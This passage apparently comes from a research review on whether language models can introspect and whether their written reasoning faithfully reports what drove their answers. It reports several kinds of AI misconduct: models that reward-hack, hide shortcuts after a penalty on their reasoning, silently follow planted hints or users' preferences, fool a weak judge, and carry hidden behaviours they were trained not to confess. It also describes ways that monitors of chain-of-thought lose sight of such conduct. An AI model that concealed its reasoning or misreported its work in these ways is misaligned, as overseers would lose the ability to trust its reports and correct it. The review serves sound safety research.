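Outsiders can't alter Claude's activations, so other researchers have turned to open models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model. They injected a concept vector while the model processed a prewritten opening exchange, and stopped injecting it before asking the model whether a concept had been injected. The model therefore wrote nothing while the vector was active, and the vector was no longer pushing it towards the concept when it answered. Any evidence of the injection had to be in the stored results from the first exchange.

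The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to answering "yes". With a plain question, this was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one, so anyone who read only its replies would have concluded that it detected nothing. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection but only to 0.8 per cent without one.

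The researchers also used the logit lens, which decodes an earlier layer's activations as if they came from the last layer. The signal appeared around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60 and fell sharply in the final two or three layers. Qwen's activations therefore contained much clearer evidence of the injection than its answers did.

Other results make it unlikely that the document taught Qwen how to look inside itself. Accuracy was the average of the model's success rates on trials with and without an injection, so guessing would score 50 per cent. When asked vaguely whether any concept seemed especially salient, Qwen scored 68 per cent without a document and 84 per cent with meaningless filler text of the same length, which helped more than any of the real documents. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

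Injection also affected some answers unrelated to introspection. It hardly changed answers to easy factual questions, but on questions that often mislead the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to questions about injection. Part of the effect may therefore be that injection shifts any answer the model is already unsure about.

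This would not explain how Qwen could tell which concept the researchers had injected. They gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice. Perfect identification would have scored 3.17 bits. With an accurate description of the injection, the model scored 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. The best of 24 combinations of question and document reached 1.66 bits. With that combination, Qwen's internal signal identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread".

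### Detection without identification

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2026 that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found that models notice an anomaly but often fall back on common words when they have to name the concept. Some of Lindsey's results fit this account. When he injected random vectors, the words Claude named followed no obvious pattern. When a less restricted version of Opus 4 reported thoughts that nobody had injected, it most often named "apple" and "elephant".

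Qwen's success at choosing the concept from a list of nine suggests that identification can sometimes succeed, though this is much easier than naming a concept without help. Prompts that improved detection in Qwen also tended to improve identification. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two in two larger models, so detection and identification may be partly separate abilities.

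Even when Claude names the concept correctly, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because in Lindsey's main experiment the vector was still active while Claude replied and could have made it say the word without noticing anything. Lindsey accepts this and regards the initial "yes" as the result that needs explaining. But an overseer couldn't learn what a model was planning from a "yes" alone.

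Lindsey suggests that some circuit responds when activations differ from what would be expected in the context. Such a circuit would have to adjust to each prompt, because activations that are normal in a poem may be unusual in a tax return. He also thinks that different introspective tasks may rely on separate, narrow circuits. In Opus 4.1, the forced-word effect was strongest with injection just over halfway through the model and absent with injection at the layer that worked best for detection. Uzay Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, have begun to study the circuits directly in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Singh and colleagues cite that paper as a first step towards identifying a second-order process that can be separated from the task.

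### General anomaly detection

In Lindsey's main experiment, the statements "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true on exactly the same trials. A model could therefore have succeeded by detecting that something was unusual, without registering that the cause was in its activations. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but began the prompt with a long series of statements such as "You are obsessed with sushi".

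At first they gave the models only two possible answers, injection or no injection. The appendix to their paper gives these figures for three of the open models:

| Model | Reported an injection: nothing changed | Reported an injection: concept injected | Reported an injection: prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

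Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the researchers changed the prompt as when they injected something. It would still have looked promising in Lindsey's original design, with some correct detections and no false alarms. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also detected injections with few false alarms, but they too reported injections when only the prompt had changed.

These mistakes are partly excusable, since the models had no way to report a changed prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore added that as a third answer, but the models still couldn't reliably tell injections from changed prompts. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B labelled real injections as injections 40 per cent of the time and as changed prompts 38 per cent. Singh and colleagues conclude that models may succeed in Lindsey's design through a general sensitivity to irregularity, so their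 success isn't evidence that they monitor their own activations.

The conclusion is reasonable about the design, but the experiment is weaker evidence of what the models lack. In the same test, Llama answered that nothing had happened on 55 per cent of the trials with a changed prompt, even though the strange statements were in the prompt. It may not have understood the task well enough for its answers to reveal much about introspection. It also reported some kind of interference on 78 per cent of injection trials, compared with 45 per cent of trials with a changed prompt and 34 per cent of untouched ones. Llama therefore responded differently to the two kinds of interference, although it was poor at labelling them.

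The injections also differed from Lindsey's in where they were made. Singh and colleagues chose the layer at which each model gave the most correct answers, which was always among the earliest they tried. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was layer 2 of 80. A vector added so early may act much like a change to the words in the prompt, which would make the two easier to confuse. In Lindsey's experiments on Claude, injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers.

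The most important gap is that they couldn't test Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations. Another of Lindsey's experiments offers some indirect evidence. He injected an unrelated word while Claude read a sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the Claude models did both much better than chance, so they could distinguish the injected word from the text. But he didn't test how the models would respond to a prompt that told them to be obsessed with something, so we don't know whether Claude would make Gemma's mistake.

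A completely general alarm should respond to any large disturbance, including a random one. Random vectors had to be considerably stronger than concept vectors before Claude reported anything, and even then it did so on only nine of 100 trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues likewise found that random noise the same size as their concept vectors had almost no effect on Qwen. The models seem to respond mainly to meaningful changes, though random changes may simply have less effect on later layers.

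Singh and colleagues accept that their test can neither rule out introspection nor prove it. A model that fails might still monitor the content of its states without knowing where they came from, and a model that passes might only have learned to recognise some telltale sign of an injection. They would be more impressed by an internal signal that generalised to different kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also used for other purposes, such as hedging its answers.

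If models do rely on anomaly detection, it will be of little use for reporting ordinary plans. When a model plans to write "accountant" after a phrase about financial records, its activations fit the context, so there would be no anomaly to detect. The forced-word experiment is better evidence on this point. The matching injection made Claude less likely to say that something had gone wrong, whereas an anomaly detector should make that more likely.

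In *LLM Introspection*, Derek Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined how far models' habit of denying that they have mental states affects their answers, and how much of the evidence could have other explanations. He describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that such complications generally undermine the case for introspection. He considers the question open because the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only the companies that developed them can examine. But since open models produce similar results for other reasons, he thinks it is up to researchers at those companies to show that their models are different.

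### Neurofeedback

In the experiments so far, the researcher chooses the state and the model reports it. Neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience, tests whether subjects can learn to recognise or change their own internal states. In one version, a volunteer lies in a brain scanner and tries to make a circle on a screen grow. A computer sets the circle's size from the volunteer's brain activity, but nobody tells the volunteer how. With practice, people can produce the activity that makes the circle grow.

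In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues showed a language model a series of sentences, each with a label of 0 or 1 that they had calculated from the model's own activations. Some labels came from a probe trained to separate morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Others came from a principal component, a direction along which the activations vary a great deal. The model then labeled new sentences with accuracy well above chance, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

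But a label calculated from activations may also be obvious from the text. Suppose "I told my baby I loved her" is labeled 1 and "I told my baby I hated her" is labeled 0. A model shown these examples can work out that kind actions get a 1, and so can anyone else who reads them.

Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, but that direction no longer corresponded to anything in the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. For the principal components, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the representations of the words before the model had processed them. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

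They found the same problem in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which asked models to judge the strength of competing beliefs in their own activations. In one example, the prompt claims that an artist worked in London, although the model has learned that he worked in Paris. Classifiers that saw only two names from the prompt did at least as well as the models in all four comparisons.

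This shows that the models could have succeeded without privileged access, though they may still have had it. The test with shuffled labels is hard to interpret because a model might have some access to its activations and still be unable to learn an arbitrary direction from a few hundred examples. But the original results no longer provide much evidence of monitoring, since reading the sentences would have been enough.

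Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether models could change their activations. In one version, a model had to write a new sentence that matched a given label, which it could do by writing something kind. In a stricter version, the researchers replaced the model's sentence with one of their own, so the text was the same whichever label the model was aiming for. The activations still shifted in the right direction.

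*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) suggests that planning could explain this. A model that had seen the examples might plan to write a kind sentence, and its activations could still reflect that plan while it processed the replacement text. The shift would then be a by-product of the plan, and the model wouldn't need to know anything about its activations.

They designed their own experiment to prevent this. They told a model to repeat the same sentence on every turn and to maximise a score, without telling it how they calculated the score. The score came from a probe that measured, for example, how positive the model's activations were. Each session lasted 50 turns. In some sessions, the model got higher scores for more positive activations, in others for less positive ones, and in the rest the scores were random. Someone who read the conversation would see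 only the repeated sentence and the scores.

Aoki and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models at five depths, with probes for sentiment, morality and truth. They also asked the models to classify the sentence after each turn, for example as positive or negative. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the activations or the models' classifications had moved significantly in the rewarded direction by the final turn. They corrected for multiple tests, so chance would produce far fewer. But all the effects were small, and more than half of the significant ones came from the sentiment data. In the sentiment results they describe in detail, both measures became more positive over time even when the scores were random.

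The models may therefore have had a little control over their activations, but there is a simpler possible explanation. A high score is good news, and reading it might make a model's activations more positive without any attempt to control them. A sentence that was already slightly positive would score higher when positivity was rewarded than when it was punished, which could produce a small difference in the expected direction.

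Models do better when the prompt names the concept to represent. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. On average, all of them represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. In Opus 4.1, the representation had faded by the last layer, so it didn't affect the sentence the model wrote. Models can evidently hold a concept in their activations on request without writing it down, but Lindsey points out that they may do this without any introspective awareness. The instruction contains the word, and the model may just carry it forward as it copies the sentence.

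## Comparing stated reasoning with what drove the decision

In everyday use, users and overseers see the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and sometimes an explanation it gives afterwards. We can treat both as reports on how the model reached its decision, and check them against independent evidence of what the decision depended on.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, which gave them evidence to compare with the model's own explanation. The circuit had two parallel paths, which together produced 95. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out only the last digit, which must be 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

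That method does give 95, but the circuit had not carried a 1. The model had probably learned from textbooks how to explain addition and learned separately how to do it, and nothing in its training required the two to agree. People who confabulate also tend to give the standard reason.

### Computation and commentary

The model can add 36 and 59 internally, so any steps it writes may only be commentary on an answer it already has. With twelve-digit numbers, it would probably need to write down intermediate results and read them back. Those steps would be part of the computation, so anyone reading them could follow it.

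Researchers can test what role a piece of reasoning plays by altering it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't depend on the text. The models depended on their written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. The model in Xu and colleagues' counting experiment seems to have depended on it, since probes could not predict the answer until the model had finished counting in writing.

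A model's written reasoning is valuable to overseers when it contributes to the model's decision. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that the company's reasoning models often wrote openly about how they would subvert a task. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) by coding agents. GPT-4o caught much more of it when it could read the agents' reasoning than when it saw only their actions and outputs.

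How much a model has to write down also depends on its design. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) cites a September 2026 report by The Information that OpenAI's Astra would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it operate outside the usual sequential thinking. If models do more of their reasoning in their activations, overseers will find less of it in the text.

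### Planted hints

In the most common test of written reasoning, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model answers A without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed its answer. The researchers then count how often the written reasoning for these changed answers mentions the hint. They call reasoning faithful if it accurately states what influenced the answer. The test doesn't require access to the model's activations.

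Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 and found that models' explanations regularly left out features of the prompt that had influenced their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions, which produced 10,276 changed answers. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit and his criterion was probably broader, so the increase doesn't show that the model had become more likely to disclose its use of hints.

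The scoring criterion matters a great deal. Young scored the same reasoning in two ways. One method accepted any reasoning that contained telltale words, such as "professor", and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The other had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

| Hint | Keywords, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
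| An expert favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Suppose a model's reasoning mentions the professor, claims to work through the problem independently, and arrives at the professor's answer. This reasoning would pass the keyword test but could fail the stricter one, because an overseer could learn from it that the hint was there, but not that it decided the answer. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint's content, since any change to a prompt can change an unsure model's answer. In those cases, the model had no influence from the hint's content to report.

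The results also depend on which text the researchers read. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that the models' reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 28.6 per cent for their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That seems too strong, because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to mention the professor again.

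*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that closed models often followed misleading hints on medical questions without acknowledging them. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini followed the hints in 80, 74 and 85 per cent of cases respectively. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did.

Nearly all these hints were wrong, which may make models more likely to mention them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A misleading hint gives the model something to discuss because it conflicts with the rest of its reasoning. Most influences on an ordinary decision don't stand out like this, so tests with wrong hints may overstate how often models would mention those influences.

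### Preferences found in files

AI agents pick up many influences from emails, documents and search results rather than from the user's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source of an influence affects what the agents' reasoning mentions. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model sees signs of the user's political views. These signs are given as either a short summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, and are placed in either the user's message or a tool result, with identical wording in both places.

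Gema and colleagues counted reasoning as open only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Their main measure is the share of all answers that follow the preference without such a statement:

silent adoption = share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that say so)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of those include a disclosure that they did, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent of all answers. The calculation includes how often the model follows the preference because a model that rarely does so has little to disclose.

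All 15 open models stated the decision less often both when the preference came from a tool and when they had to infer it from raw material. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. The models could evidently read the material. When 11 of them were asked in a separate task which side each item pointed to, all 11 were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

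The researchers also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect tailored answers, which it separated from other answers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.71 to 0.73. Seeing the reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. OpenAI found a much larger benefit for reward hacking. One likely reason is that a coding agent has to work out how to cheat a test, often in writing, whereas a model can slant an opinion without extra steps.

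### Decisions that precede the reasoning

Planted hints show that something influenced an answer, but not when. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that models had made a decision before they began reasoning. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests and descriptions of software tools, and the models had to decide whether to call a tool. The researchers recorded the activations just before the first word of reasoning and trained a simple probe to predict the eventual choice from them.

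The probe's area under the ROC curve was above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Its accuracy fell soon after the reasoning began and recovered by the end. The choice it detected at the start matched the one it detected at the end more than 80 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early reading may have been wrong.

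Some requests came with no suitable tool, so the probe may only have detected what any reader could have guessed from the prompt. To test whether the activations influenced the decisions, the researchers steered the models with a vector, calculated as the average activations before "tool" decisions minus the average before "no tool" decisions. They added it to encourage tool calls and subtracted it to discourage them. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and whether the vector was added or subtracted. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

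The written reasoning usually changed to fit the new decision. In one example, the user asks to hear "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen explains that it can't play music. With steering, it notes the mismatch but rationalizes using the volume control to play the song, and sets the volume to 100. GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified what had changed in each response. On one set of requests, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen call a tool. They judged that Qwen had invented facts, settings or intentions to support the call in 53 of these cases, and had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds in the other five.

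This is good evidence that written reasoning can rationalise a choice that something else caused. It is weaker evidence that the model had already made the choice before the reasoning began, because the researchers kept the steering vector active while the model wrote and may have been influencing the decision at every step. A cleaner test would steer the model only at the last position before the reasoning.

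Qwen was easier to steer when it reasoned. At the strongest setting on the same requests, steering produced a tool call in 62 per cent of cases with reasoning and 29 per cent without. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that reasoning also failed to protect models when they judged sources. With reasoning on or off, three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B placed more trust in sources that described their methods plausibly, even when the numbers made no sense.

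In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) combined probes with planted hints. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions, hinting at each option in turn. They call a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, resistant if it kept a different answer, and aligned if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Aligned and motivated responses can look the same to someone who sees only the hinted version of the question, because both end with the hinted answer.

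They then set aside every response whose reasoning mentioned the hint. Before the models had written anything, probes could predict motivated responses about as well as GPT-5-nano could detect them from the complete reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, the probes were better than GPT-5-nano at telling motivated responses from aligned ones. GPT-5-nano is a small model, though, and the researchers had trained the probes on thousands of labelled examples, so a better reader might find more in the text. The early probes might have detected that a model was unsure of the answer and therefore easy to sway, rather than that it had decided to follow the hint.

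At the end of the reasoning, probes could also recover the hinted option from Qwen's and Gemma's activations more than 86 per cent of the time, even though the text never mentioned it. Accuracy remained high even when the model had not followed the hint. This shows that the model still represented the hint, but not that the hint decided the answer.

### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can also make reasoning less informative through training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning.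 The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning seems to have caused the fall. The 61 per cent fall was in how often the model used certain words. The share of shortcuts it mentioned fell less steeply, from 88.8 to 63.6 per cent.

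Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 20 out of 100 tasks and never mentions one it didn't take. At the first rate of silence, it would mention about 18 of them, and 2.7 per cent of the other 82 reports would hide a shortcut. At the second rate, it would mention about 13, and 8.3 per cent of the other 87 would hide one. An overseer who counted admissions would think the model had improved, although it took just as many shortcuts and a report that mentioned none was now three times as likely to hide one. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

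Stated reasoning can also omit what drove a decision without any such penalty. Young reports that Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make models exploit hints more often, and that the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. The training evidently taught the models to use the hints without teaching them to disclose it.

### Why a report is missing

A model may leave out what drove its decision because the information never reaches the process that writes the report. The information may also reach that process but go unreported, either because nothing in the prompt calls for it or because training taught the model to leave it out. A planted-hint experiment can't distinguish these cases on its own, because in all of them the hint changes the answer and the report doesn't mention the hint.

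The easiest explanation to test is that the model wasn't prompted to report. Gema and colleagues repeated their experiment with an instruction to attribute all relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. Silent adoption of preferences from tools fell in GLM 5.2 and both DeepSeek V4 models, so these models could probably have reported more than they did originally. In the Qwen 3.5 models, the gap between tools and user messages narrowed, but mainly because silent adoption rose for user messages. The gap widened in four other models. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning made little consistent difference.

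An instruction that produces more admissions may not make them more accurate. A model could start mentioning every hint it sees, whether or not the hint mattered. Mirtaheri and Belkin's aligned responses would make a good control. Researchers could ask a model whether the hint had changed its answer, both when it had and when the model would have given that answer anyway. If the model said yes equally often in both cases, it would only be reporting that the prompt contained a hint. If it said yes more often when the hint had mattered, researchers should have a second model make the same judgement from the same text, to check whether any reader could see the difference.

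Lack of access is harder to establish. The reading task in Gema and colleagues' study shows that the models could identify the preference, but a model can do that without any information about how the preference affected its answer. A successful probe doesn't establish lack of access either. The arithmetic case is more persuasive because the model described the wrong method when researchers asked it directly, and there was no obvious reason for training to discourage a true answer. But this is only one example, and the model may have taken the question as a request for a method that a person could follow.

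To show that training caused the silence, researchers need to compare versions of a model. Google had versions from the start and end of one training run, and a second run without the pressure. Outsiders usually see only the finished model. Google's comparison doesn't show whether the trained model could still report its shortcuts. It may have learned to leave them out of its reasoning, or to take them with so little deliberation that it had less to report. Researchers could ask the early and late versions directly about shortcuts they had just taken. If the late version admitted them, it still had the information after training. If it denied them, it might have lost the information or learned to deny shortcuts in its answers too, and researchers would have to examine its activations to find out which.

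## Training models to report on themselves

Ordinary training does little to reward a language model for describing its own processing accurately, so developers could try training it on accurate descriptions. Binder and colleagues used fine-tuning to improve models' predictions of their own output, but a model can make such predictions just by running the task internally. Teaching a model to report what its decisions depend on is harder, and a model that learns to do so may still not be monitoring its own processing.

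### Randomly chosen preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100. The character takes the option with the higher score:

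score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Here w₁ to w₅ are the weights and a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes, converted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −60 for natural light, and the condos differ only in these two attributes. Condo A rates 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for light, so it gets 72 − 48 = 24 points. Condo B rates 0.5 and 0.1, so it gets 40 − 6 = 34. Macbeth chooses B, although most buyers would prefer A.

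The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 choices by each character. The examples showed the options and the choice but never how heavily the character weighed each attribute. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a choice and report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute, so the models couldn't infer the weights by looking back at their choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

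Because the weights were random, common sense could not predict them. A model that assumed everyone likes natural light would be wrong about Macbeth and about roughly half the other characters who care about it. But the fine-tuning was imperfect, so some ordinary tastes may have survived in the models' choices. To check, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models the same questions, and their answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights that the fine-tuned models used.

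In a second round of training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. GPT-4o's reports now accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in its actual weights, up from 29 per cent. The highest correlation the researchers know of in people is about 0.80.

The improvement also spread to choices the researchers had not trained, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. For these, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. This is encouraging because overseers mostly want to know about preferences that nobody deliberately trained into a model. However, it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the weights were no longer random, so a model could guess what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The training may have taught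 it to express such guesses better on a scale from −100 to 100. Training a second model on the same reports would show how much of the improvement depended on access to the first model's preferences.

### Stored knowledge or live monitoring

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. They point out that the fine-tuning that gave the models their preferences may also have taught them to report those preferences. Singh and colleagues describe this as a difference between stored self-knowledge and real-time monitoring. A vegetarian doesn't need to observe herself choosing lunch to say that she doesn't eat meat. Fifty examples may similarly have taught a model that Macbeth dislikes natural light, and it could use that fact both to choose for him and to describe his preferences.

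Researchers could test whether a model relies on stored knowledge or monitors its decisions by taking a model that normally counts natural light against a condo and steering it to count light in the condo's favour during a single decision. After the steering had stopped, they could ask what weight the model had given light in that decision. A model that relied on stored knowledge would still report a negative weight, while one that had monitored the decision should report a positive weight.

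The distinction matters for plans. Macbeth's weights are the same for every choice he makes, so a model can learn them once. But whether a model has settled on "accountant" or "auditor" varies from one sentence to the next, so no stored fact about the model could supply the answer.

Earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) has the same ambiguity. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risks, and the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking, even though the training data never described the behaviour. But as Plunkett and colleagues note, training a model to seek risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking.

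Wang and colleagues found that the ability is severely limited when the behaviour appears only after a narrow trigger, such as a rare word in the prompt (cited in Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*). These are the behaviours ordinary testing is most likely to miss.

### Reporting hidden behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own behaviours. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and gave each a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its own behaviour when attached. They wanted the adapter to also work on copies it had never been trained with.

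They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An investigating agent that could use the adapter identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool. The agent had ten guesses for each model, which raises the success rate for every tool.

The adapter worked less well on behaviours that the model already had when the adapter's training began. Shenoy and colleagues tested two such behaviours, and the model described them in 8 and 10 per cent of its answers. When they added the same behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22 and 26 per cent. The adapter may partly have learned to report how a copy of the model differs from the original, which would not help it report behaviours the original already had.

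Kutsyk and Zieliński tested an adapter of this kind on seven hidden behaviours in versions of Qwen3-14B and found that its rate of correct reports ranged from 100 per cent to zero. Where it failed, more than 95 per cent of its reports described behaviours that the model did not have.

Even without such an adapter, models can make false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B confessed to each of four traits in 17.5 to 20 per cent of relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 per cent. One trait was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do, so a few of these confessions may have been accurate. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted behaviour gave a specific and sinister-sounding confession, drawing most of the details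 from the question. A detailed confession is therefore poor evidence of a behaviour unless researchers know how often models without that behaviour produce one.

### Admitting broken rules

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report on what they have just done. After the model answers, developers can ask it for a separate report on which instructions it should have followed and whether it did. During training, they reward this report only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer, so the model can admit that it cheated without lowering its reward.

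In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't reliably count words as it writes, so it puts "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. In its confession, it reports that it did not meet the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4 per cent. The share of violations that it hid also depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 22 per cent if the model broke them in 20 per cent of cases, and 5.5 per cent if it broke them in 80 per cent.

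The method may resist some attempts to game it. When OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge, the model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was easier than inventing a story the judge would believe. However, *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that disclosure of failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, so a model that confesses reliably may stop as training continues.

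These confessions are useful, but they need not involve privileged access. Anyone can count the words in the letter, and the model can reread what it wrote just as an outside auditor could. OpenAI says most of the missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. Rewarding honesty can remove a reason to hide a known violation, but it can't make the model report one it never noticed.

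### Explaining internal computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Qwen3-8B, and separately a Llama model, to predict the results of interpretability experiments on Qwen3-8B. In one task, they replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of". In another, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. In both, they recorded whether Qwen3-8B's answer changed and to what. The table shows how often the predictions were entirely correct.

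| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The result for hints is striking because models often leave hints out of their reasoning. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about half. Training brought out an ability that the untrained model's answers had not shown. But the trained copy could have succeeded by self-simulation, working out what it would answer without the hint.

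Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's advantage over Llama as privileged access, but similarity between models could also explain it. In a third task, models had to describe what kind of text activates a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76 out of 100, the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.

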